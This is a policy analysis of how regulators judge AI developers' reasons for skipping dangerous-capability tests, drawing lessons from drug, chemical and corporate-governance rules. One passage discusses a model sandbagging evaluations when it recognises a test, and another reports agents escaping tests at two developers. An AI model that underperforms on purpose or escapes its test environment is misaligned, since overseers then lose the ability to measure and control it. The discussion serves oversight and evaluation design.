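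The objective is probably the hardest part to set. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. No experiment on Model B could measure a probability that small. A claim that Model B is about as safe as Model A is much easier to check, but it is useful only if somebody has assessed Model A properly.

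A safety case also has to justify the developer's own policy. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer relying on its safety framework must explain why following it avoids unacceptable risk. If the framework exempts distilled models and Model B is one, the developer has followed its framework but still has to show that distilled models are safe to release without the exercise.

The paper's example includes a kind of end date. It allows for one year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, plus some additional training, and the developer must write a new case once the model exceeds these allowances. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories to the EU's Code must also repeat the full assessment when the circumstances that supported their justification for accepting a risk would no longer hold. The text by Samwald and colleagues also requires signatories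 to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind their forecasts of when a model will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far. A reviewer could reasonably ask the same of a developer that skips a test, since it is also making a forecast.

### When good writing hides a missing fact

A common objection to safety cases is that a persuasive document can make an unsafe system look safe. Buhl and colleagues report that critics say safety cases give false assurance because an adequate case is very difficult to write and review. Buhl and colleagues accept that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. They also warn that inadequate cases may sometimes pass because review is subjective.

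Suppose the developer writes three careful pages about Model B, describing Model A's tests at length and truthfully reporting that Model B scored 46 percent on a biology benchmark where Model A scored 58. The developer doesn't mention that Model B refused to answer a third of the questions, which the scoring counted as wrong, while Model A answered them all. Model B therefore got 69 percent of the questions it answered right (46 out of every 67). The questions it refused may have been harder, so it might score below 69 percent if it answered everything. But an attacker who can bypass the refusals might well find Model B more useful than Model A, and the reviewer couldn't learn this from the three pages.

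Reviewers should write their own list of assumptions before they read the developer's argument. The list would include "the testers drew out everything Model B can do", and the reviewer would find nothing in the document that addresses it. Someone who starts with the developer's account will tend to check the claims it makes and overlook the assumptions it leaves out. It also helps to ask for the individual answers as well as the average, and to have a colleague write the case against release. If doubts remain, the reviewer can ask for a small part of the missing work. Running 50 of the questions on a version of Model B without refusals would probably have exposed the problem in a day.

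This reply only partly answers the objection, because a reviewer cannot list every relevant fact, and only the developer's staff may know some of them, such as a late change to the training data. The main defences are penalties for misleading answers and protection for whistleblowers. Still, the objection is no argument for dropping written reasons. A developer that gave none would hide the refusals just as well, and the reviewer would have no statement to hold it to.

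### How much a lower score proves

Under the EU's Code, the comparison between models depends partly on whether the new model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks. Each score is only an estimate, because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. The size of this error can be calculated with basic statistics.

Suppose two models each attempt n independent tasks, with probability p of success on each. Each result is 0 or 1 and has variance p(1 − p), so the variance of a model's average score is p(1 − p)/n. If the models attempt separate sets of tasks, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2p(1 − p)/n), which is √(0.5/n) when p is 50 percent.

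If two models each attempt 100 tasks and succeed on about half, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is √0.005, or about 7.1 percentage points. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 14 points either way. With 1,000 tasks per model, the margin falls to about 4.4 points. Margins are largest when success rates are near 50 percent; at 10 percent, the margin for 100 tasks per model is about 8 points.

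A small benchmark therefore makes "no higher" a poor test, because it can miss a real improvement or flag a model that hasn't improved. If Model B is five points better than Model A, it will still score no higher about a quarter of the time with 100 tasks per model. If the two models are equally good, Model B will score higher by chance about half the time, so it would score no higher on all of five separate benchmarks only about once in 32 attempts. The allowance for negligible error is meant to help such harmless models, but it also lets a developer explain away a real increase.

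A developer whose new model is really five points better than the old one could also run ten small benchmarks and report only the two or three on which the new model happens to score no higher. The reviewer should ask for the list of benchmarks the developer chose before it saw any results, and for the results of every benchmark on that list.

It would be better to fix a margin in advance and check whether the evidence rules out an increase that large. Suppose the margin is five points and the reviewer accepts a 5 percent risk of passing a model that is exactly five points better. The observed difference must then be at least 1.645 standard errors below five points. If the developer also wants an 80 percent chance of passing when the two models are equal, that requires a further 0.842 standard errors. Five points must therefore be at least 2.487 standard errors, so the standard error can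 be no more than 2.01 points. Setting √(0.5/n) equal to 0.0201 gives about 1,240 tasks per model.

Giving both models the same tasks reduces this number. On each task, the difference between their scores is zero if both succeed or both fail, and plus or minus one if only one succeeds. If the models are equally good overall but have different results on a share d of the tasks, the standard error is √(d/n). Two unrelated models with 50 percent success rates would differ on half the tasks, which gives the same formula as before. Sibling models tend to fail the same tasks, so they might differ on only a fifth.

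| How the models take the test | 95% margin, 100 tasks | 95% margin, 1,000 tasks | Tasks per model to rule out a five-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | 13.9 points | 4.4 points | About 1,240 |
| Same tasks, different results on 20% of them | 8.8 points | 2.8 points | About 500 |

To use the smaller numbers, the developer has to report how often the models' results differed, which is easy if it kept the individual answers. The tasks must also be independent of each other. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions in 100 groups of ten, and a model that can answer one question in a group can answer them all, the benchmark contains only as much information as 100 independent questions. Asking the same question ten times reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers but doesn't make the benchmark broader.

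Model B scored 12 points below Model A on one biology benchmark (46 against 58) and 8 points below on the other (55 against 63). If each benchmark has 100 tasks, and we treat the results as independent to be cautious, we can be 95 percent confident that Model B is at least half a point worse on the first. On the second, it could be up to 3.4 points better. With 500 tasks per benchmark, Model B is at least 6.8 points worse on the first and 2.9 on the second. The same scores can be weak or fairly strong evidence that Model B is worse, and a reviewer can't tell which unless the justification includes the number of tasks.

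Developers need large benchmarks only when the two models are close. If Model B is truly 12 points worse, about 110 separate tasks per model are enough to rule out a five-point rise with the same confidence. When the models are close, it may be simpler to run the missing test, though that test also has limits. An exercise with 16 participants per model, each of whom either succeeds or fails, has a margin of error of about 35 points. It could show that Model B is dangerous in absolute terms, but it would be nearly useless for showing that Model B is slightly safer than Model A.

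### What a light benchmark can miss

These calculations only describe error in the score. A benchmark with 10,000 tasks can measure the wrong thing very precisely.

A model can look weaker than it is because the testers make too little effort to draw out its ability. The Code's examples of how to do this include more computing time, better prompts, supporting software and further training, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The number of attempts also makes a large difference. A model that solves a task 20 percent of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 67 percent of the time. If the developer gave Model A five attempts and Model B only one, Model B could look much weaker even if the two were equally able. Identical settings can also be unfair to Model B, because the developer may have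 spent months finding prompts that suit Model A.

Tools can change which model scores higher. A quiz mostly measures what a model remembers, and a smaller model usually remembers less. With web search, Model B could look up much of what it doesn't remember, so it might gain more from the tool than Model A. The developer should therefore run the benchmarks on both models with the tools customers will have.

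A model may also recognise that it is being tested and do worse on purpose. *Declare and Justify* gives this as one reason why testers may fail to find the limit of a model's abilities, and the Code requires evaluations to minimise deception by the model. When two models are compared, Model B may score lower than Model A because it recognises the benchmark more often. A developer could look for this by rewriting some questions as ordinary requests, by reading the model's written reasoning, or by briefly training the model on similar tasks to see whether its score rises sharply. None of these checks is conclusive, but a developer that has tried none of them can hardly claim to know that the lower score reflects weaker abilities.

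### Two justifications for Model B

Suppose outside evaluators ran an expert biology exercise on Model A, and the developer does not want to repeat it for Model B. The developer could write, "Model B is a smaller sibling of Model A, which independent experts have tested thoroughly. It scored lower on every biology benchmark we ran and received the same safety training. Our specialists concluded that repeating the exercise would add nothing."

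Every sentence may be true. The table compares this justification with a stronger one that the same developer might have written.

| What the reviewer looks for | Weak justification | Strong justification |
|---|---|---|
| The missing test and its question | "The exercise", with no question | The expert exercise: how far can Model B help a trained person plan an attack? |
| The claim | Repeating the exercise "would add nothing" | In the app and without tools, Model B adds no material biological risk to Model A's |
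| Ways to misuse the model | Nothing | Two outside biologists compared the models and considered whether a cheaper model makes mass attempts easier |
| Whether benchmarks predict the exercise | Nothing | Four earlier models came in the same order on the benchmarks and in the exercise |
| Effort to draw out ability | Nothing | Refusals removed, prompts tuned for each model, five attempts each |
| Scores | "Lower on every biology benchmark we ran" | 46 against 58 and 55 against 63, with 500 tasks each, on benchmarks chosen beforehand |
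| Safeguards | "The same safety training" | The same attacks on both models succeeded no more often on Model B |
| Facts that would defeat the claim | Nothing | Training records show no added biology data, and the developer will not publish the parameters |

The reviewer should refuse the weak justification. Refusal doesn't mean that Model B is dangerous. The developer may be able to fill most of the gaps from its existing records in a week or two. If it can't fill them before the launch date, the reviewer might allow a 30-day release to a few hundred vetted customers, with biology requests blocked. The developer would then have to supply the evidence or end the release.

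The strong justification also has a weakness. Even if the benchmarks were unrelated to the exercise, both would rank four models in the same order about once in 24 times. The matching order is reasonable evidence, but it comes from older models, which the developer may have trained differently. A sensible decision would be to accept the justification for six months, and end that acceptance early if the developer adds tools, retrains the model on biology or discovers a serious weakness in Model A. The reviewer could also ask for the exercise on every third or fourth sibling, to check that the benchmarks still predict its results.

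The same steps work when the developer says no evaluator was available. Dated letters and draft contracts would show how early the developer searched and what it offered. It is harder to check whether the developer rejected candidates only for lack of qualifications, because people disagree about who is qualified. The AI Office has held a workshop on this and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It is also seeking expert advice on embedded evaluations, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*.

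### The powers of the AI Office

In the EU, the AI Office is the main reviewer. It has received information from developers since August 2025, but it could not compel them to provide any until 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers the Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. A developer with a poor justification will therefore probably face questions before formal action.

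*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the Office can use in sequence. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office can demand documents and information, such as the individual benchmark answers for Model B. If these are insufficient, under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a technical interface or to the source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments during discussions about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

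The Office's most useful power against a bad justification is evaluation, because it can run the missing test instead of arguing about whether the test was necessary. But the test would come after release, and an exercise with human participants could take months to arrange. In the meantime, the Office would have to decide whether the developer's weak reasons are enough to justify restricting the model.

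Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to be heard. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

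The same maximum applies to a developer that ignores an information request, answers it misleadingly or incompletely, or refuses the Office access to a model. (Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for these failures, but the text of the article does not contain one.) This gives the Office a reason to ask formal questions about a justification it doubts. If it asks how often Model B refused to answer and the developer leaves out an unfavorable figure, the Commission can fine the developer for the incomplete answer without having to prove that Model B is dangerous.

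Developers that have not signed the Code may get more requests for information and for access to their models, according to Commission guidelines quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The Commission also expects them to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's one by one. A non-signatory without outside evaluators would have to mention that in such a comparison.

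The Office's weakness is its small size. In May 2026 Christoph described the unit that supervises the most capable models as small, and the supply of independent evaluators who could help it as even smaller. He cites a report by the organization Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A specialist might need several days to review a single omission in the way described above, so a small unit will have to choose which justifications to examine closely. It could sensibly start with those where the scores are close, the reference model is old, or the new model has more tools.

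### The Scientific Panel

The Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appoints in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. The European Commission says most of them work in academia, in fields including evaluation, cyber attacks and methods of risk assessment. Three of the members, Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, helped lead the drafting of the Code, so they should know what its exceptions were meant to cover. Anderljung also co-wrote the paper on safety cases. The Office has appointed another member, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, as its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*.

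Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for having systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons, and the Panel may include information it has gathered on its own initiative. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, at least a simple majority of the members must support the alert, which means 31 of the 60. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but does not have to.

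An alert is a poor way to challenge the omission of a test, because the Panel would have to point to a concrete risk from Model B, and the missing test is what would have identified it. If the developer left out the biology exercise, the experts might be sure that its reasons are bad but have no specific danger to report. An alert would be easier to justify if an independent researcher had already made Model B do something harmful. Otherwise, the experts would probably do better to informally advise the Office to request information about the developer's justification.

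### What the EU has done so far

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets. One concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

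So the Office has already asked some leading developers how they use outside evaluators. A developer that relied on one of the Code's two exceptions would presumably have had to say so in its reply. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that all the companies had replied and that the Office was analysing their answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. She told the same journalists that developers must have external experts test very capable models, but did not mention the exceptions, perhaps only for simplicity.

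In October the investigation turned to the agents that had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 6 November it sent them further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. The companies had reported incidents to the Office, but Virkkunen said the Office had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

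Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches in these cases, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Some argue that it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's answer that the Office will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The dispute matters less for an ordinary omission, because the full assessment is due before the model goes on sale. But if the developer skips a test before using a model inside the company, the Office may have no clear power to object until something goes wrong.

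The Office has therefore used its power to request information, but it has not announced an evaluation of its own, a restriction on a model or a fine. The Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and related developments, and the European Commission's page about the Panel, updated on 5 November, mentions no qualified alert. By early December 2026, there was no public decision accepting or rejecting a developer's justification for skipping a test. An acceptance might never become public, because developers send their full reasons only to the Office, which can accept them by asking no further questions.

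## How well have such reasons been checked in other fields?

For decades, companies in other fields have had to give reasons for skipping a test or departing from a rule. Drug companies submit their reasons to expert reviewers in advance. Chemical companies in the EU file theirs with an agency that examines only some of them, and British listed companies give theirs to shareholders.

### Predicting the result of a rat study

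Some drugs cause cancer only after long use. If patients will take a medicine for six months or more, regulators usually expect its developer to test it for cancer risk in rodents before approval. Since 1997 the standard approach has been a two-year study in rats and a second study in mice. The rat study alone uses 500 to 700 animals, according to the industry scientists Vahle, Dybowski and colleagues (2024) in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments*.

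This standard comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common testing rules. Its revised guideline, S1B(R1), lets a company argue that the rat study would add nothing to what is already known about the risk to people. In the European Medicines Agency's edition, EMA's *ICH guideline S1B(R1) on testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals* (2022), the argument must cover six kinds of evidence:

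- what the drug's biological target does, and whether it has any connection with cancer
- whether the drug also acts on other targets
- tissue changes in shorter animal studies, especially a six-month study in rats
- signs of hormonal disturbance
- damage to genes
- effects on the immune system

If this evidence shows that the drug is either likely or unlikely to cause cancer in people, the company may propose to skip the rat study. If the evidence is inconclusive, it should run the study. The company should consult the regulator only if it wants to skip the study. The guideline doesn't formally require permission, but the same regulator later decides whether to approve the drug, so few companies would ignore its answer. Companies normally still run the mouse study, which provides some direct evidence even if the argument for skipping the rat study is wrong.

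Before ICH adopted this rule, its regulators tested whether such arguments work. In earlier research on 182 drug compounds, when three warning signs were absent, the rat study found no drug-related tumours 82 percent of the time. But people looking back at finished studies can choose whichever warning signs happen to fit the results. From 2013, ICH therefore asked companies to write down their arguments before the rat studies began or while they were still in progress.

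*ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Each company predicted which tumours the rats would develop and stated whether the study was worth running, without using any interim results. Regulators from the EU, Japan and the United States, and later from Canada and Switzerland, judged each argument independently, without knowing which company or drug it concerned. When a rat study ended, they classified its result before looking at the matching argument, then compared the two.

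The regulators ended up with 45 complete cases. In 31 of them, the company claimed that the rat study was unnecessary because the drug was very unlikely to cause cancer in people. All the regulators who reviewed the claim agreed with it in 12 cases, some did in another 12, and none did in the remaining seven.

Bourcier and colleagues conclude that companies could have avoided about 27 percent of the rat studies (the 12 unanimous cases out of 45). This figure is probably too high for drugs in general, because the companies chose which drugs to submit and ICH especially wanted cases where the study looked unnecessary. ICH (2016) reported that the first 25 submissions amounted to about a third of the rat study plans that a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) committee received over the same period. If that share held and none of the other drugs would have qualified, companies could have avoided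 only about 9 percent of the studies.

### How often the predictions were right

In 17 of the 31 claims, the company predicted that the drug would cause no tumours in rats or people. At least one regulator agreed with 12 of these predictions. The rat studies then found no drug-related tumours for nine of the 12 drugs, were inconclusive for two, and found uterine cancer for one.

Only 13 of all 45 rat studies were clearly positive, so 11 out of 12 is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who picked 12 of the 45 drugs at random would have had at most one positive result about 7 percent of the time. The reasoning therefore probably helped, but the study is too small to show how much.

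In the other 14 claims, the company expected tumours in rats but argued that they would arise in a way that does not apply to people. At least one regulator agreed with 12 of these claims too, but the predictions about rats were much less accurate. Only four of the 12 studies were clearly positive for tumours, and three were unclear. Some tumours also appeared in unexpected places. For one insomnia drug, the reviewers expected tumours of the liver and of one type of thyroid cell, but the rats developed leukaemia and a cancer of another type of thyroid cell.

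The regulators kept their view of the insomnia drug because the tumours appeared only at more than 60 times the exposure expected in patients. This is a sensible reason, and they concluded that none of the tumours seen with this group of drugs pointed to a risk for people. But if regulators reach the same conclusion whether rats develop the predicted tumours or quite different ones, the rat study is a weak test of that conclusion.

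In a six-month study of a heart drug, the rats' uteruses became heavier and somewhat dilated, but neither the company nor the regulators recognised this as a warning. Every regulator who reviewed the argument for skipping the two-year rat study agreed that it would add nothing. In that study, rats developed uterine cancer at about twice the exposure expected in patients. Further research would be needed to establish whether the same could happen in people.

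ICH's guideline now treats an unexplained change in the weight of a reproductive organ as possible evidence of hormonal disturbance. The regulators learned this only because the company ran the study that everyone had considered unnecessary. One failure in 12 unanimous decisions is about 8 percent, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from under 1 percent to 38 percent.

Of the seven drugs for which no regulator accepted the claim, four had clean rat studies and three had positive or unclear ones. The four clean results don't show that the regulators were wrong to refuse, because a company can guess the right answer without giving a good reason for it. In many of these cases, the company had not explained a worrying finding from the shorter studies.

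Companies also took a more favourable view of the finished studies than the regulators did. The regulators called eight of the 45 results unclear, and the companies had reported seven of those eight as negative. The two sides disagreed about tumour counts they had both seen, so we should expect wider disagreement about a test that nobody has run.

### What made the arguments fail

Missing information caused many of the disagreements. Some companies left out how the body breaks down the drug, or didn't discuss similar drugs. Normally, a company could supply such details when a regulator asked, but the study's design allowed little of this. Regulators might therefore refuse a smaller share of claims in practice than they did in the study.

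The incentives were also unusual. Vahle and colleagues point out that the companies could not benefit directly from taking part, since they had to run the rat study whatever the regulators thought. They had no reason to hide a bad sign, but not much reason to write a careful document. When a good argument can save a company two years of work, we should expect the company to write more carefully and perhaps less candidly.

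Regulators were most cautious about drugs with a new kind of target. They generally agreed that these drugs needed stronger evidence because nobody had experience with similar ones, according to an ICH statement quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The study included 12 such drugs, and regulators unanimously agreed that the rat study was unnecessary for only two of them. For one, the company had finished a two-year rat study of a comparable drug that it had abandoned. For the other, rats in the six-month study showed no worrying changes at 54 times the exposure expected in patients. Both drugs then had clean two-year studies.

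Results from similar drugs were a useful but rough guide. A company developing a diabetes drug expected tumours in the adrenal glands, testicles and kidneys, because related drugs had caused them, but its rats developed only adrenal tumours. With a blood pressure drug, some regulators thought the molecule was too different from related drugs for their results to count. Its rat study found no drug-related tumours, as the results from those drugs had suggested.

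Regulators seem to have applied the rule consistently since it took effect. The FDA set up a forum of reviewers to discuss companies' submissions, according to ACT Signature Webinars' *ICH S1B(R1)*. Lhasa Limited's *Insights from the experts* quotes Todd Bourcier as saying that in 20 of 22 cases seen by two or more agencies up to 2024, the agencies had independently reached the same conclusion. But consistent decisions can all be wrong, as they were for the heart drug. Such mistakes are also harder to find now, because companies usually don't run the rat study once a regulator accepts their argument.

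### Waivers for trials in children

Both the EU and the United States also require companies to study many new medicines in children, and here a company needs a formal waiver to leave the studies out. *The influence of the European paediatric regulation on marketing authorisation* gives the grounds that EU law accepts:

- the disease occurs only in adults
- the studies are not feasible, or would not be expected to bring children a significant benefit
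- the drug is unsafe or ineffective in children

A waiver may cover all children or only some age groups. A company with a good reason to delay the studies, but not to skip them, can instead get a deferral, which lets it postpone them until after the drug is approved for adults.

The EMA's Paediatric Committee judges the requests. According to *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations*, it includes experts from the member states and six members who represent health professionals and patients' organisations. The FDA has a similar committee. *Mandatory requirements for pediatric drug development in the EU and the US* compares the two agencies' decisions about new drugs, counting each disease or condition a drug was meant to treat.

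| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions reviewed | 337 | 212 |
| Waivers for all children | 113 | 78 |
| Waivers for some age groups | 141 | 100 |
| Most common ground, across both kinds of waiver | No significant benefit, or too few patients (65%) | Studies impossible or highly impracticable (87%) |

About a third of the conditions got a full waiver in each place, so waivers are routine. Many diseases hardly ever affect children, so this doesn't mean the reviewers are lax. The grounds for waivers look very different in the two places, probably in large part because the laws are worded differently. If a disease is extremely rare in children, a European reviewer can say that there are too few patients, while an American one can say that the trial is impracticable. Anyone who later compares the reasons AI developers give in Brussels and California will also have trouble telling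 real differences from differences in legal wording.

About half of the EU's full waivers (58 of 113) were class waivers, which work as exemptions. The agency decides once that a type of product needs no studies in children, and each later product only has to belong to that type. This saves work, but the original decision can become outdated. In 2015 the EU revoked its class waiver for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. *Clinical trials in pediatric ALS* reports that companies then submitted four plans for ALS drugs. The agency granted individual waivers for two but refused them for the other two because the drugs might benefit children, a possibility that nobody would have had to consider under the class waiver.

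The Paediatric Committee must publish its opinions and decisions on waivers, except for commercially confidential information. According to *Cardiovascular Paediatric Medicines Development*, the EMA's public records have a separate category for refused waivers, so outsiders can count refusals as well as approvals. They may still struggle to follow the reasoning. *Framework conditions facilitating paediatric clinical research* reports that a European research network suggested the committee make its waiver decisions more transparent.

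These counts don't show how often the committees were right. If the EMA waives a trial because it judges that a drug would not benefit children, someone would have to run that trial to find out whether the judgment was wrong. Doctors sometimes prescribe adult medicines to children anyway, and their experience might expose a few bad decisions, but it is a poor substitute for the missing trial. The ICH study is valuable because the companies completed the tests they had argued against.

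### Replacing chemical tests with arguments

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, dates from 2006 and requires manufacturers and importers to register their substances with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on their hazards. *Internationalization of Read-Across as a Validated New Approach Method (NAM)* explains that companies need more data the more of a substance they sell. Annex XI of the law lets a company replace a standard test with an argument that the test is scientifically unnecessary, technically impossible, or unnecessary given people's exposure to the substance.

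One popular argument is "read-across", in which a company uses test results from a similar substance. Suppose a company must find out whether a new solvent harms unborn animals. If the body turns it into the same products as an older solvent that passed this test, the company can use the older results, which saves money and spares animals. The argument fails if the new solvent also produces something the old one didn't. The EU Code's exemption for similar models depends on the same kind of reasoning.

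About 75 percent of REACH dossiers use read-across for at least one property, according to *Toward Good Read-Across Practice (GRAP) Guidance*. About 18 percent of the 850,000 study documents used for REACH registrations relied on read-across or on grouping similar substances. Companies submitted about 10,000 registrations in the 2010 and 2013 rounds. ECHA published the first framework for assessing these arguments only after both rounds, so thousands of companies had written theirs before they knew in detail how the agency would judge them.

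A company can start selling a substance without ECHA first accepting its argument. ECHA checks whether each dossier is complete, and later examines the content of a sample. The law originally required the sample to include at least 5 percent of the dossiers in each tonnage band, and the European Commission raised the minimum to 20 percent in 2020.

The results have been poor. *The “EU chemicals strategy for sustainability” questions regulatory toxicology* describes companies' failure to supply the required information as one of the biggest obstacles to identifying substances of concern. National authorities had complained about this failure for years, and the REACH Compliance research project had documented it in detail. The paper attributes this to weak monitoring and enforcement rather than to the requirements themselves. Authorities can order a company to supply missing data, but the procedures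 take so much time and staff that they often don't work.

Some of these gaps don't involve read-across, since a dossier can lack both the test and any argument for omitting it. But the slow procedures also matter when a company gives a bad argument, because it can normally keep selling the substance while the agency disputes that argument. A weak argument may therefore be almost as useful to the company as a strong one for several years.

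Outside readers do not make up for the limited checks. *Chemical alternatives assessment of different flame retardants* used REACH dossiers to compare the hazards of different products and found the dossiers to be a comprehensive source. But the companies had selected the data themselves, the quality varied, and some studies were old reports without enough detail. The identity of the tested substance could be confidential, which keeps readers from judging whether a study of a "similar" chemical is relevant.

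Readers may not learn of a problem even when an authority has found it. *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks* explains that ECHA's public website doesn't show when authorities have judged a study unreliable or asked for new data. A manufacturer looking for a safer ingredient could therefore choose one based on a study that regulators have already rejected. Something similar could happen under the EU Code if the AI Office privately doubted the report on a model that other developers were using for comparison. A regulator that reviews reasons after release should at least publicly mark the disputed ones.

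### Explaining to shareholders

British listed companies must follow a corporate governance code or explain why they haven't, and this requirement has a longer record than any rule on AI. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004, under a successor to the Cadbury code. Compliance rose, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations.

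Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno's *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2005), an earlier version of the study, used companies' annual reports to check compliance with eight provisions, such as having a majority of independent directors among the non-executives. Each provision a company reported on in a given year counted as one observation. Companies complied in 8,712 of the 10,288 observations, or 84.7 percent.

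This leaves 1,576 departures. Companies gave no explanation for 17 percent of them, even though the code required one. The researchers classed an explanation as specific if it mentioned checkable facts about the company, and as general if it did not. For example, the aviation company BBA said it had not named a senior independent director because three non-executives had joined within the past year and the board needed time to settle. The pest control company Rentokil Initial said only that its directors' long contracts were in the company's best interests.

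For a typical provision, about two in ten departures had a specific explanation, six had a general one and two had none. The researchers did not judge whether the specific reasons made business sense, so the share of good reasons may have been lower than that. A phrase such as "best interests of the company" fits any departure from any rule, much like the claim that repeating a test on Model B "would add nothing".

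Companies seldom improved a weak explanation, and most repeated the same one every year until they began to comply. Of the companies that stopped complying, only one gave a specific reason that was more than temporary. Shareholders seem to have pressed companies to comply rather than to give better explanations.

The supermarket chain Morrison is an extreme case. It departed from six of the eight provisions and had no non-executive directors. Its annual reports explained these departures poorly or not at all, but shareholders apparently did not object while the business did well. In July 2004, after taking over its rival Safeway, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its history, and three more followed. Shareholders pressed for change only then, and by September 2005 the company had appointed five non-executive directors.

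Investors might have earned more by reading the explanations. Companies that complied or gave specific reasons returned about 5 percentage points more a year than companies that gave general reasons or none. Adjusting for company size and the ratio of book value to market value widened the gap to over 12 points. The researchers did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, the gap suggests that few investors were using the explanations, even though they had money at stake.

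Britain's Financial Reporting Council found that 94 percent of companies followed all, or all but one or two, of the code's provisions in 2014 (Hinks, 2015, *More scrutiny on the way for ‘comply or explain’*). The regulator still planned to look more closely at the explanations from companies that did not comply.

Defenders of "comply or explain" could fairly call this a success. Average compliance per provision had already risen from 76.7 percent in 1998 to 91.4 percent in 2004 without a statute. Some of the rise might have happened anyway, since the collapse of Enron and WorldCom in 2001 and 2002 made investors everywhere care more about company boards. If publishing reasons had the same effect on AI developers, they would skip fewer tests, which would be good for safety. But shareholders could also threaten to sell their shares, and most readers of a system card can't put similar pressure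 on a developer.

### Why the records differ

| Rule | Who judges the reasons | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat cancer studies | Drug regulators | Before the company drops the study | In the trial of the rule, no regulator accepted 7 of 31 claims, and regulators split on 12 |
| Trials in children | Expert committees at the EMA and FDA | Before the company drops the trial | Many waivers and some refusals, of unknown accuracy |
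| REACH | ECHA, for a sample of dossiers | Usually after sales begin | Missing data remain a major problem, and correction is slow |
| UK governance code | Shareholders | After the company publishes its annual report | About eight in ten departures had a general explanation or none |

Companies wrote weak reasons for drugs as well as for chemicals and boards, but drug regulators could refuse them before the company acted. If they refused, the company had to run a study. Under REACH, the agency has to go through a long procedure to undo what the company has already done.

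The regulators also had different workloads. The ICH regulators received about one argument a month in the study's first two years, and several agencies read each one. ECHA received thousands of registrations at a time. If it had needed to approve every argument in advance, it might have approved them with little scrutiny or delayed the whole chemical industry. AI's volume is likely to be closer to that of drugs, since the EU Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to cover few companies. A small team of specialists could read all of their justifications carefully, unless the companies each release dozens of variants.

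Drug regulators also had a fixed list of required evidence, so they could see immediately when a company had said nothing about hormones. Shareholders had no such list, and a company could give a stock phrase as its explanation. The Code lists conditions for its similar-model comparison, which is a good start, but general frameworks written under California's law don't have to include such a list.

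The drug regulators' greatest advantage was knowing how the tests had turned out. AI developers could get the same kind of evidence much sooner, because a biology exercise takes weeks and a rat study takes two years. Before running the expert biology exercise on Model B, the developer would write down why it thought the exercise was unnecessary and predict the result. A reviewer would judge the reasons without seeing the result, and then compare the two.

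Showing that accepted reasons are reliable would still take many cases. To be 95 percent confident that they fail less than 5 percent of the time, reviewers would need 59 accepted cases in a row without a failure (0.95 to the 59th power is just under 0.05). At 20 such cases a year, this would take about three years, and by then the first models in the sample would be obsolete.

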